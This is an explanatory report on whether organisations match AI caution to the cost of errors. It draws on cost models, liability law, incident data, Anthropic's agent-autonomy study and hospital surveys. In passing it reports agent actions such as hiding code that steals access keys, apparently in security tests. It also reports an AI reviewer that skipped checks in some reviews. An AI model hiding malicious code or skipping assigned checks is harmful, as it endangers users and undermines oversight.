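# Do organisations deploy AI more carefully where mistakes cost more?

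## What would it mean for caution to match the cost of errors?

Proportionate deployment is the practice of using artificial intelligence (AI) more cautiously where its errors would do more harm. Engineers applied the same principle before AI, building wider safety margins into bridges than into garden sheds. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a hospital, insurer, bank, employer, police force or software team. It usually buys the system from another company, the vendor. Few people would dispute that a hospital should take more care over a tool that looks for tumours than over one that books appointments. It is less clear whether deployers behave this way, because savings, competitors and vendors' promises also influence their decisions and may outweigh the possible harm.

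### Harm and caution

Severity is how much harm one error does, including whether anyone can undo it. An unnecessary operation is more severe than a wrongly blocked bank card, partly because the bank can unblock the card within the hour and the operation can't be undone. Probability is how often the system errs. Detectability is the chance that someone notices an error before it does harm. It is lower for a missed tumour, which may stay hidden for a year, than for a wrong appointment time, which someone notices at the reception desk.

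Systems that screen or classify can also flag something that is not there (a false positive) or miss something that is (a false negative), and the two errors rarely do equal harm. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, describes a typical case from financial services, the screening of investors' names against a reference list. A missed name is a regulatory incident, while a false match is an operational cost. Each kind of error therefore needs its own probability and loss, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

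Caution is harder to observe than harm. Four measures capture most of it:

1. Whether the deployer uses AI for the task at all.
2. How much autonomy the system gets, that is, how far it decides or acts without a person's approval. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, distinguish three steps: a person decides, a person approves, or the system decides. They also count how easily staff can override the system and how quickly they would notice a failure, and they let the worst of these scores stand for the whole.
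3. How the deployer tests the system before use. The weakest form is to accept the vendor's results. Local evaluation, on the deployer's own data and cases, is stronger.
4. How the deployer monitors the system afterwards, and whether it withdraws a system that fails.

A deployer can be strict on one measure and lax on another. A hospital may require a doctor to approve every output without ever having tested the tool on its own patients.

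### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an AI system saves an amount *s* on each case, errs in a fraction *p* of cases, and causes a loss *L* with each error. The average loss per case is *pL*, so using the system without checks pays if *s* exceeds *pL*. In human review, a person checks or approves an output before it takes effect. If each review costs *c* and catches a fraction *d* of the errors, it prevents an average loss of *dpL* per case, so it pays if *dpL* exceeds *c*.

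If 2% of cases contain an error, checking a case costs $20, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, then checking 100 cases costs $2,000 and stops an average of 1.2 errors. The checks save money only if an error costs more than about $1,667.

At higher losses, the best choice depends on how much the system saves. If it saves $60 per case, and we assume for now that the old way of working makes no errors, unchecked use is best when an error costs up to $1,667. Between $1,667 and $5,000, it is best to use the system with a check. Above $5,000, even the errors the reviewer misses cost more than the system saves, so the deployer should leave the task to people. In this example, a deployer who only weighs costs against savings will still be more cautious when errors are more severe.

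*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads figures out of financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if *q* is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that an output is correct and *r* is the error rate that remains after review. With the numbers above (*q* of 98%, *r* of 0.8%), the threshold is again $1,667. It follows that using one cut-off for every field in a document is generally wrong, because a misread total and a misread postcode do different damage. It also follows that the fewer errors reviewers catch, the more an error must cost before review is worthwhile. If they caught 5% of errors instead of 60%, the threshold would rise from $1,667 to $20,000.

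AI reviewers seem to respond to the consequences of an error when they know them in full. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review drafts by another AI. Under its instructions, each look-up took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. Nine look-ups covered every line, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average once the stated error rate passed 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all near that rate. At a rate of 5%, where skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews.

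Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office in which human reviewers are the bottleneck. In this model, the level of risk that justifies a review falls as a missed error does more harm, and rises as the reviewer's backlog grows. So an overloaded department has a reason to skip reading drafts that it would have read in a quieter week, even though an error in them would do just as much harm.

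Srivastava and Sah calculate expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the severity of the harm. They prove that, under their assumptions, the cheapest level of automation falls as severity rises, so proportionate deployment means automating less where errors do more damage. In their example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, with a failure rate of 3% and a loss of $50,000 per harmful error. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, the share drops to 15% and the loss to $225,000. Review therefore reduces the expected loss by $1,050,000 a month, far more than the $100,000 the reviewers cost.

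The numbers are invented. The $50,000 per error covers fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, but not what a wrongly refused applicant loses. If each error had cost the lender $4,000 instead, the reviewers would have saved it $84,000 a month, which is less than they cost, however badly the applicants fared.

### Who bears the loss

The borne share is the part of an error's cost that falls on the deployer rather than on patients, applicants, suspects or users. A deployer that bears 5% of the loss weighs its $20 check against only that 5%, so the check pays off for the deployer only when an error's total cost is above about $33,333. With the earlier $60 saving, the two viewpoints compare as follows.

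| Loss per error | Best course for society | Best course for a deployer that bears 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Use without a check | Use without a check |
| $4,000 | Use with a check | Use without a check |
| $20,000 | No use | Use without a check |
| $50,000 | No use | Use with a check |
| $200,000 | No use | No use |

When an error costs $20,000, the check would avert $240 of expected harm per case for $20, but it would save the deployer only $12. At error costs between $1,667 and $33,333, society gains from the check but the deployer has no financial reason to buy it. The deployer in the right-hand column does become more cautious as severity rises, but only at $33,333, far above the $1,667 at which the check starts to benefit society. Testing only whether caution rises with severity would miss this gap.

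Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the same result in a general model of an economy with many deployers. Each deployer chooses how much to spend on verification, and it spends too little whenever it bears less than the full social cost of failures. As its share of that cost approaches zero, so does its spending on verification. Catalini, Hui and Wu add that deployers also underspend because one deployer's checks produce tools, precedents and know-how that all the others benefit from for free.

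Several forces move the borne share, and liability is the most direct. But victims must first trace a harm to someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes how hard this is when developers, application builders, deployers and users all had a hand in the outcome. Contracts shift losses too. Providers of AI legal services, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), frequently limit their liability in their terms, and many are young companies with little money. A firm with $1 million in assets has no more to fear from a $50 million claim than from a $1 million one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental accidents. Trout sees compulsory insurance as a remedy, because a premium that reflects the risk makes the firm pay for it in advance. (Trout works for an AI insurance company.)

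European law covers the harm AI causes unevenly. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right held that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was enough. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable, without proof of fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

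The risk of reputational damage can partly substitute for legal liability in making organisations careful. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in chatbots and similar applications, found reputational damage to the deployer in almost 90% of cases and legal liability in just over 10%. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of the reputational cases, and the deployer frequently took the system offline. However, the share of cases with reputational damage was almost certain to be high, because the collection includes only failures that became public and errors that nobody hears about don't harm the deployer's reputation.

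Trout's survey of the economic literature finds that market pressure supports care better when an accident harms a customer than when it harms a third party. Customers can leave or refuse to pay, but a rejected job applicant was never the employer's customer, and a suspect cannot choose another police force. Competition may push vendors to offer safer products, but it may also leave each with too few sales to recover the fixed cost of safety research. Regulators can use fines to increase the share of an error's cost that the organisation bears, or they can require checks directly.

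Nobody has directly measured how much of the harm from AI errors companies bear themselves, but their filings provide indirect evidence. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a harm should appear in filings once the company expects to pay for it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, before and after the event. In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as security holes and false output, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies that had only deployed the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, against 58% for companies that had provided it. Although the study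 observes disclosures rather than costs, and a single accident may be too small to matter to investors in a very large company, the pattern is what one would expect if much of the harm falls on other people.

### Buying on the vendor's word

The rule assumes that the deployer knows *p*, but a buyer usually has only a demonstration and the vendor's figures. To measure how far a demonstration can mislead, Ahuja ran six document tasks from financial services on four AI models, each in three set-ups, and repeated every combination three times. Of the 72 combinations, 57 got one case entirely right in a single run, which is what a purchasing committee sees. Only 32 met a stricter standard requiring 99% accuracy across all cases, the same answer to the same input, genuine citations, and a stated confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones. One model scored 93% across all the tasks but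 32% at reconciling accounts. The standard is Ahuja's own and the sample is small, but most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, which suggests that the true gap is wider.

The same experiment shows why the buyer's questions affect how much checking reviewers must do. If a tool gives no indication of its confidence, reviewers have no grounds for skipping any of its output and must check all of it. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share of output they had to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 cases.

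If buyers cannot tell a well-tested product from a careless one, they will not pay extra for the testing. Catalini and colleagues expect a "lemons" market, named after used cars whose faults only the seller knows, in which cheap, unaudited systems crowd out better ones. Local evaluation is the obvious remedy, but it also costs money, and a deployer that bears 5% of the harm has as little reason to pay for a good test as for a good check.

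### When delay is the costly choice

The calculation so far assumes that the old way of working produces no errors, which is never true. If people err in a fraction *h* of cases, the AI adds harm of (*p* − *h*)*L*, which can be negative. Suppose staff err in 3% of 10,000 cases a year, an AI system errs in 2%, and each error costs $50,000. Each year of delay then leads to 100 avoidable errors and $5 million in losses. Doubling the cost of each error would double those losses, so high stakes are a reason to deploy such a tool rather than withhold it.

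The system's error rate, *p*, and the human error rate, *h*, are seldom known for the same cases. A system may do better on average but worse for one group of patients, or it may repeat one mistake at every site where different people would have made different mistakes. Suppose the deployer thinks the system is equally likely to err in 1% or 5% of cases, while its staff err in 3%. Adopting the system without testing it would gain nothing on average, because its expected error rate is also 3%. A test that showed which rate was correct would be worth 1% of the cost of an error, *L*, per case, because the deployer would adopt the system only if it were better than the staff. Over 10,000 cases, the test would be worth $100,000 if an error costs $1,000, and $5 million if it costs $50,000. Higher error costs reliably justify spending more on testing, but whether they also justify waiting depends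 on how people perform now.

Liability can also cause a useful tool to go unused. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who must decide whether to rely on an AI system that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. When doctors face higher liability for errors on these patients, they at first stop using the tool for them, and the patients lose whatever benefit it offered. The vendor finds it worthwhile to improve accuracy for the group only once liability passes a certain level, and use then expands again. The paper has no data, but its model shows that making doctors bear more of the cost of errors can reduce their use of a tool instead of improving how they use it.

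### How risk frameworks grade stakes

Risk frameworks turn these quantities into categories. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, adapt a two-axis scheme from engineering standards. System influence is the weight of the AI's output relative to other evidence in the decision. Decision consequence is the effect of getting the decision wrong, and it combines severity, probability and detectability. Each axis runs from low to high, and the resulting grade sets the degree of human control. At the highest grade, a person decides and the AI only advises. At the middle grade, a person approves each output. At the lowest, the system runs by itself under supervision. Patient scheduling, with medium influence and low consequence, gets the lowest grade.

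Loan approval is high on both axes, which puts it in the top tier. But elsewhere the same paper gives credit approval as an example of the middle tier. If two specialists can place the same decision in two tiers, a bank that prefers the cheaper tier will easily find reasons to choose it.

The grid's second weakness is that it still rates a tool "medium" when the tool has great influence over a trivial decision. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, avoid this by making irreversibility a multiplier. They score each action of an AI agent for how far its effects spread, how uncertain it is and similar features, then multiply by how hard it is to undo. An agent that only reads files therefore scores zero, however high its other scores are. Irreversibility mattered more than any other factor in their validation, where removing it lowered the rank correlation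 from 0.948 to 0.751. They again use the expected-cost rule to decide when a person should intervene, which is when the loss avoided exceeds the cost of the review.

Frameworks of this kind describe how careful a deployer ought to be, but they cannot predict how careful it will be because they leave out the share of the cost of errors that the deployer bears.

### What a real test would need

An ideal test would take a large sample of AI deployments, grade the severity of the errors each could make, score each on the four measures, and check whether caution rises with severity when savings and the share of losses each organisation bears are held constant. No such dataset exists. Srivastava and Sah set out the requirements for studying a related question, whether more automation leads to more harm. They ask for more than 500 incidents from several sectors, at least 75 of them from systems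 with little automation. Experts would have to code the level of automation, and researchers would have to convert financial losses, injuries and outages to a common scale. They would also need records of near-misses, the failures that staff caught in time, and above all the number of deployments from which the incidents came. Legal thresholds above which a person must review a decision could then help to distinguish causation from correlation.

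Incident counts cannot show which sector deploys AI more carefully unless we also know how many systems each sector runs. A low count may reflect great care, little use, or incidents that went unreported. If 1,000 hospital systems had 40 reported incidents and 100,000 customer-service systems had 400, the hospitals' rate would be ten times higher.

Harms caused by AI often go unrecorded. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters a database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the people running the database then find the report and judge it to be in scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker easily meets these conditions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that such data typically reflect what people report more than how often harm occurs. This skews any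 comparison by severity, because the gravest errors attract the press, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to measure incidents relative to use by comparing an index of incidents with the growth in AI use. Its sources are biased in different ways: public attention inflates the incident count, journalists lose interest as AI use becomes routine, and the number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as the harm. Newer collections lack the details needed to test whether organisations match their caution to the cost of errors. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, but too little information on how much authority each system had, whether the damage was reversible, or what it cost. It also notes that successful controls are seldom reported. Incident databases don't record deployers whose caution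 prevents incidents, so evidence on caution has to come from sources that also cover organisations where nothing went wrong, such as surveys of deployers and regulators' files.

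## Across the economy, is AI used more cautiously where errors cost more?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that organisations use AI more cautiously where errors do more harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods far more slowly than researchers invent them. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm, and write that safety already sets "extremely strong" limits on its speed there, which regulators often enforce.

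### Old models in serious decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor base this claim on about 50 applications of "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict what a person will do, or what will happen to them, and making a decision about them based on the prediction. For example, courts predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and child-protection agencies predict which children are at risk. Most of the applications use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small number of hand-picked factors. Few use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none uses transformers, the design behind modern chatbots.

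The essay names safety as a major reason for this lag. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to predict from tests how it will behave in use. Hospitals found this when a tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Danger also slows learning. A chess program can improve by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put each version on the road only as widely as was safe.

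The list of applications comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan. They searched news stories, academic papers, and the contests and datasets on Kaggle, a data-science website, and found 47 applications. They counted an application if someone was using it, if Kaggle had a contest or dataset for it, or if an academic paper had suggested it. Some of the 47 may never have affected anyone, so the list can't show what share of deployed systems use old methods. It is also dated. The team compiled it in March 2022 and updated it in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, which may be one reason it contains no transformers.

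The definition leaves out software that learns to copy experts' past judgements, such as tools that look for disease in medical scans, although errors there can be just as serious. And if serious consequences keep models simple, the models behind trivial decisions should be more complex. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that social media companies use increasingly general machine learning to recommend posts, but they don't count the models used for either kind of decision.

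Deployers may also choose simple models out of habit or thrift. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, has access to 137 facts about each person, yet researchers found that a model with two facts predicts almost as well. When extra complexity adds so little accuracy, a deployer has no reason to add it, whatever the stakes. The credit-scoring company FICO said it kept regression because people can understand how it arrives at a score, which sounds like caution. But FICO had also found that complex models did only slightly better, so it gave up very little accuracy. A clearer case of caution would be a deployer that turned down a much more accurate model because it could not test the model properly.

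Some companies chose complex systems. Upstart, a lending platform, uses more than 1,600 pieces of customer data. Facebook uses random forests to identify users at risk of suicide, and the police may visit those it identifies. According to Wang and colleagues, Facebook had released no figures on the accuracy of these models.

Simple models can also be deployed carelessly. Courts across the US use a risk score that its developers built and validated on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. Another score, the Public Safety Assessment, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A score that meant a 20% risk in the original data might mean about 2% there, so judges who rely on the usual cut-off detain too many people. Local evaluation would have revealed the problem.

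AI can also be highly autonomous in serious decisions. Wang and colleagues quote the makers of Velogica, a system for pricing life insurance, as saying that people underwrite fewer than 5% of applications. Upstart says it fully automates more than 75% of loan decisions. Both are sales claims, but they show that these vendors expect customers to want less human involvement, even in decisions that matter a great deal to the applicant.

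Deployers shut down many systems only after researchers or journalists had published how badly they performed. Oregon dropped a tool for screening families for child abuse after critics found racial bias in a similar one in Pennsylvania. In the Netherlands, authorities using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and the cabinet eventually resigned. The harm in these cases was severe from the start, but the deployers seem to have acted because of the publicity.

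The same list therefore supports two conclusions. New methods may be slow to reach serious decisions, but prediction has not been. In 2023, Wang and colleagues complained that prediction had spread so quickly that people now took it for granted. A deployer can use an old model to make decisions about thousands of people's loans or liberty, so the model's age is little evidence of how much care the deployer took.

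*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work and objects mainly to what they infer from this. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research into the causes of the delay. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that observers disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now.

### Why costly mistakes might deter adoption

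Economic theory gives one reason to expect the pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The economist Timothy Bresnahan argued that companies adopt AI where mistakes do little harm and where the AI's decisions barely affect the rest of the business. Amazon's product recommendations meet both conditions, since a shopper can ignore a bad suggestion and the warehouse works as it did before. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2020) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level*.

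In the model, an organisation makes several connected decisions, each made by a different person. One decision depends on outside conditions that AI can predict, such as next month's demand. The usual choice for this decision is fairly safe, and everyone else plans around it. Sometimes the AI recommends a different choice. Following that advice brings a gain if it is good and a loss if it is bad. Either way, the other people's plans no longer fit, because the decision-makers cannot communicate in the basic model.

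Suppose that in 100 decisions the AI recommends departing from the usual choice 12 times. Ten of the departures are right and gain $1,000 each, two are wrong, and each of the 12 costs $200 in disrupted plans. The gains come to $10,000 and the disruption to $2,400, so the organisation does better to ignore the AI if each wrong departure loses more than $3,800. That limit is lower when decisions are more closely tied together, because each departure then causes more disruption. If the disruption cost $600 per departure, the limit would fall to $1,400.

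Disruption can prevent adoption even when the AI is never wrong. Agrawal and colleagues show that the organisation should then still ignore it if

α ≤ *q*(*K* − 1)γ

where α is the gain from getting the first decision right, *K* − 1 is the number of other decisions, γ is the value of making each of them fit the first, and *q* is the probability that the person responsible knows how to make it fit. How often the AI has a prediction to offer does not appear in the condition, because every prediction that someone acts on brings the same gain and the same disruption.

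The result about costly mistakes assumes that the usual choice is the safe one and that the organisation bears the whole loss. In medicine, the usual choice may be to send a patient home, which is the most harmful error if the patient has an undetected tumour. When others bear part of the harm, the model predicts caution only about the organisation's share. The model is also purely theoretical.

The model has an exception that matters more as AI improves. If a better version of the AI turned one of the two wrong departures into a right one, the limit would rise from $3,800 to $8,600. Such an improvement is worth more when mistakes are more expensive, so the organisations with the most at stake gain the most from it. Agrawal and colleagues imagine Amazon sending goods to customers before they order them. Amazon would have to collect a parcel from someone's home after each wrong guess, so the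 plan makes sense only once the predictions are very good. By this reasoning, slow adoption in high-stakes work may be a temporary response to unreliable AI, and observations from 2022 or 2023 may be a poor guide to 2026.

Interviews with professionals support the theory only in part. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, spoke to 16 people in the US who worked in medicine, law, journalism, or public health and welfare, or who had studied those who did. They wanted to know why an individual chooses to use a tool or leaves it alone, which is a separate question from whether the employer buys it. They identified four factors:

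1. The person's background, including their confidence in their own expertise.
2. What they believe about the AI, such as how often it errs and how easily they could tell.
3. The consequences for themselves, including lawsuits, damage to their reputation and extra work.
4. The consequences they expect for others, such as their employer, patients or clients.

Severity matters mainly through the last two, and the interviewees said a lot about their own liability. One from medicine did not want an algorithm giving instructions unless someone also took over the liability. One from law described judges who worried that an AI-assisted mistake would count against them if they later ran for office. This is the borne share again, applied to an individual. The interviewees were also more comfortable with AI in low-stakes work, and two from medicine saw administration as the natural place for it.

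But stakes do not explain the differences between professions. Lawyers use AI to search large collections of documents, whereas doctors seldom use it to search patients' histories. Mistakes can be serious in both cases, since a lawyer who misses a vital document may lose the case and face legal consequences. But lawyers bill by the hour, so faster searches lower clients' bills and let the firm take on more clients. Doctors already had established tools, such as standard risk scores, and doubted that AI would add much. Ease of checking also mattered. One interviewee in public health trusted AI with spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work.

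Only two of the 16 interviewees came from law. All 16 already had experience with AI, so the sample leaves out people who avoid it altogether. The interviews took place between October 2023 and October 2024, when AI models were much weaker than they are now. Interviewees may also prefer to explain their choices by mentioning their patients' safety rather than their workload.

### How much freedom do AI agents get?

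Records of AI systems' actions avoid this last problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined AI agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. These agents use tools to do things like run code or send messages, and each use of a tool is a "tool call". The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. They had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 that it could do substantial harm. Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how independently of human instructions the agent was acting. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

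| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys (probably a security test) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
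| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. This would happen if deployers gave agents less autonomy in riskier work, but also if they ignored risk completely, because most of the actions were low-risk. For example, if 5% of groups were risky, 30% were highly autonomous, and the two were unrelated, only 1.5% would be both. The table exaggerates any trade-off because Anthropic chose the groups in it as examples of either high risk or high autonomy. A better test would compare how much autonomy agents get in risky and harmless work of the same kind.

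Anthropic also looked for safeguards. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring about the total amount of harm, but it leaves only about 8,000 calls to examine for extra care. The overall percentages don't show whether people checked those calls more often than the rest, as they would if deployment were proportionate to risk.

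In Anthropic's comparison of simple and complex tasks, human involvement depended at least partly on how convenient it was. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. Complex tasks are not always high-stakes, and an agent that spends hours writing a program may do no harm. But the complex tasks also included searching for unknown security flaws without supervision, where the potential harm is large.

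Experience had a similar effect among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the caution came from the agent, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

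People also let the agent work for longer without stepping in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects played a part. The figures give no sign that any of this depended on how serious an error would be. Leaving the agent alone for longer may still be sensible in programming, where tests catch many mistakes before they affect anyone. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in the question, concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

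The study covers a single vendor, and the ratings come from that vendor's own model. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that when Claude reported no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true figures for human involvement are therefore probably lower than 73%, 87% and 67%. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The researchers could not separate real use from tests, and several of the riskiest groups seem to be security tests. They also left out groups with too few customers, which protects privacy but may hide rare and dangerous uses.

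The risk scores are also rough. Claude rated unsupervised cryptocurrency trading only half a point riskier than sending meeting reminders, and the researchers could not tell whether the trades were real.

### Reading the adoption figures

Business surveys cover many more organisations, but they record only the first of the four measures, whether an organisation uses AI at all. In the US, the Census Bureau put the share of businesses using AI at 5–6% in 2024. The share has risen since, and it is highest in the information sector, which includes computing and publishing firms. The EU's statistics office reported a rise from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, with Denmark highest at 42%.

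Other surveys give very different numbers. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia in which 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of those firms had seen no material effect on employment or productivity. The results depend on which firms take part and what the questionnaire counts as AI. Adoption figures also count a firm that tries a chatbot once a month the same as one that has automated a department. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about individuals, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

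The lead of computing and publishing does not by itself show that organisations use AI more cautiously where errors do more harm. Programmers and editors can usually correct a mistake easily, but their firms also have digital data, staff who understand the tools, and work that people do at a desk, which could also explain the lead.

Pulito and colleagues linked two surveys of Danish firms with at least five employees (2,326 responses in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024) to government records of each firm's size and workforce in 2022. Larger firms and firms with better digital systems were more likely to adopt almost every kind of AI. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to use established techniques such as machine learning, while those with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. The surveys did not measure how much harm an error could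 do, so they cannot show whether the stakes also affected adoption.

Differences in firm size alone can create a large gap in AI adoption between sectors. If 60% of large firms and 20% of small ones use AI, regardless of the stakes, a sector where 10% of firms are large will have an adoption rate of 24%, and one where 60% are large will have a rate of 44%. If the first sector happens to do more dangerous work, its lower adoption will look like caution even though risk played no part in its firms' decisions.

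AI use also depends on the kind of work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares occupational tasks with records of where people use Claude. There was no recorded use for firefighters reporting on the state of a fire, but there was also none for flight attendants announcing delays or telephone operators pressing buttons, where a mistake would do little harm. People do these tasks in person or with their hands, so a chatbot is of little help whatever the stakes, and the lack of use is not good evidence of caution.

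The cost of checking is harder to separate from caution. Almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic points out that a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. If AI saves $60 on a task and a proper check costs $5, the deployer can check the work and still save $55. If the check takes an expert half an hour and costs $100, AI saves money only if the deployer skips the check. A careful deployer will then avoid AI even for some tasks where errors do only moderate harm. Difficult checks and severe errors often occur together, as they do in medicine, so low AI use there could reflect either.

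Surveys of what people demand of AI are hard to interpret when they combine different kinds of work. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) asked people how accurate AI needs to be at work and in their personal lives, but acknowledges that "work" includes both surgeons and people who draft internal memos. It recommends collecting data on individual tasks and the risks people see in them.

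Comparing whole sectors has the same drawback. A hospital may use AI to plan shifts, write letters and look for tumours, and a survey will count all three as AI use in health care. The number of hospitals using AI could double through shift planning alone, with no change in how they use it for diagnosis. Comparing tasks within one organisation is more informative because its size, data and staff are largely the same for each. If a hospital tests its tumour software on its own patients but accepts the vendor's figures for the shift planner, the severity of errors is a much more plausible explanation for the difference, although regulation and the cost of testing may also play a part.

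## How carefully do hospitals test the AI they use on patients?

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys US hospitals about their computer systems each year and has asked about AI since 2023. The AI questions cover use, testing and monitoring, which are three of the four measures of caution. The chief information officer usually answers for the hospital. Between 51% and 58% of hospitals took part each year from 2023 to 2025, and researchers weight the answers to represent hospitals of every size and type.

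### Where hospitals use AI

The early surveys concentrated on predictive AI, software that gives each patient a score, such as the risk of returning to hospital or of missing an appointment. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals had such software in their electronic patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict which inpatients would get worse, where an error can be fatal. Billing and scheduling were less common uses but grew faster. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%.

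The recent growth therefore fits proportionate deployment, but the most common use is one of the most dangerous. Chang and colleagues point out that relatively few hospitals use AI to recommend treatments, and suggest that the risk of errors may be the reason. They support this suggestion only with a university web page about medical billing. Another possible explanation, based on their own figures, is what suppliers offer. Among hospitals that used AI from the company that supplies their patient records, 53% used it to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that got all their AI elsewhere. A wrong treatment does as much harm in both groups, so much of the difference probably comes from the supplier. Suppliers also matter for predictive AI in general. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading records system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest.

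The surveys don't measure autonomy, but how the tools work gives some indication of it. Software that predicts inpatient risk typically raises an alert, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. Staff can catch a false alarm by examining the patient and dismissing the alert. But if the software misses a sick patient, there is no alert to review, and the patient depends on staff noticing the illness themselves.

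### How many hospitals test

In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had tested for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients. After installation, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models. A hospital that tested only one of its ten models would count towards these figures. Fewer hospitals covered all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for evaluation or monitoring after installation.

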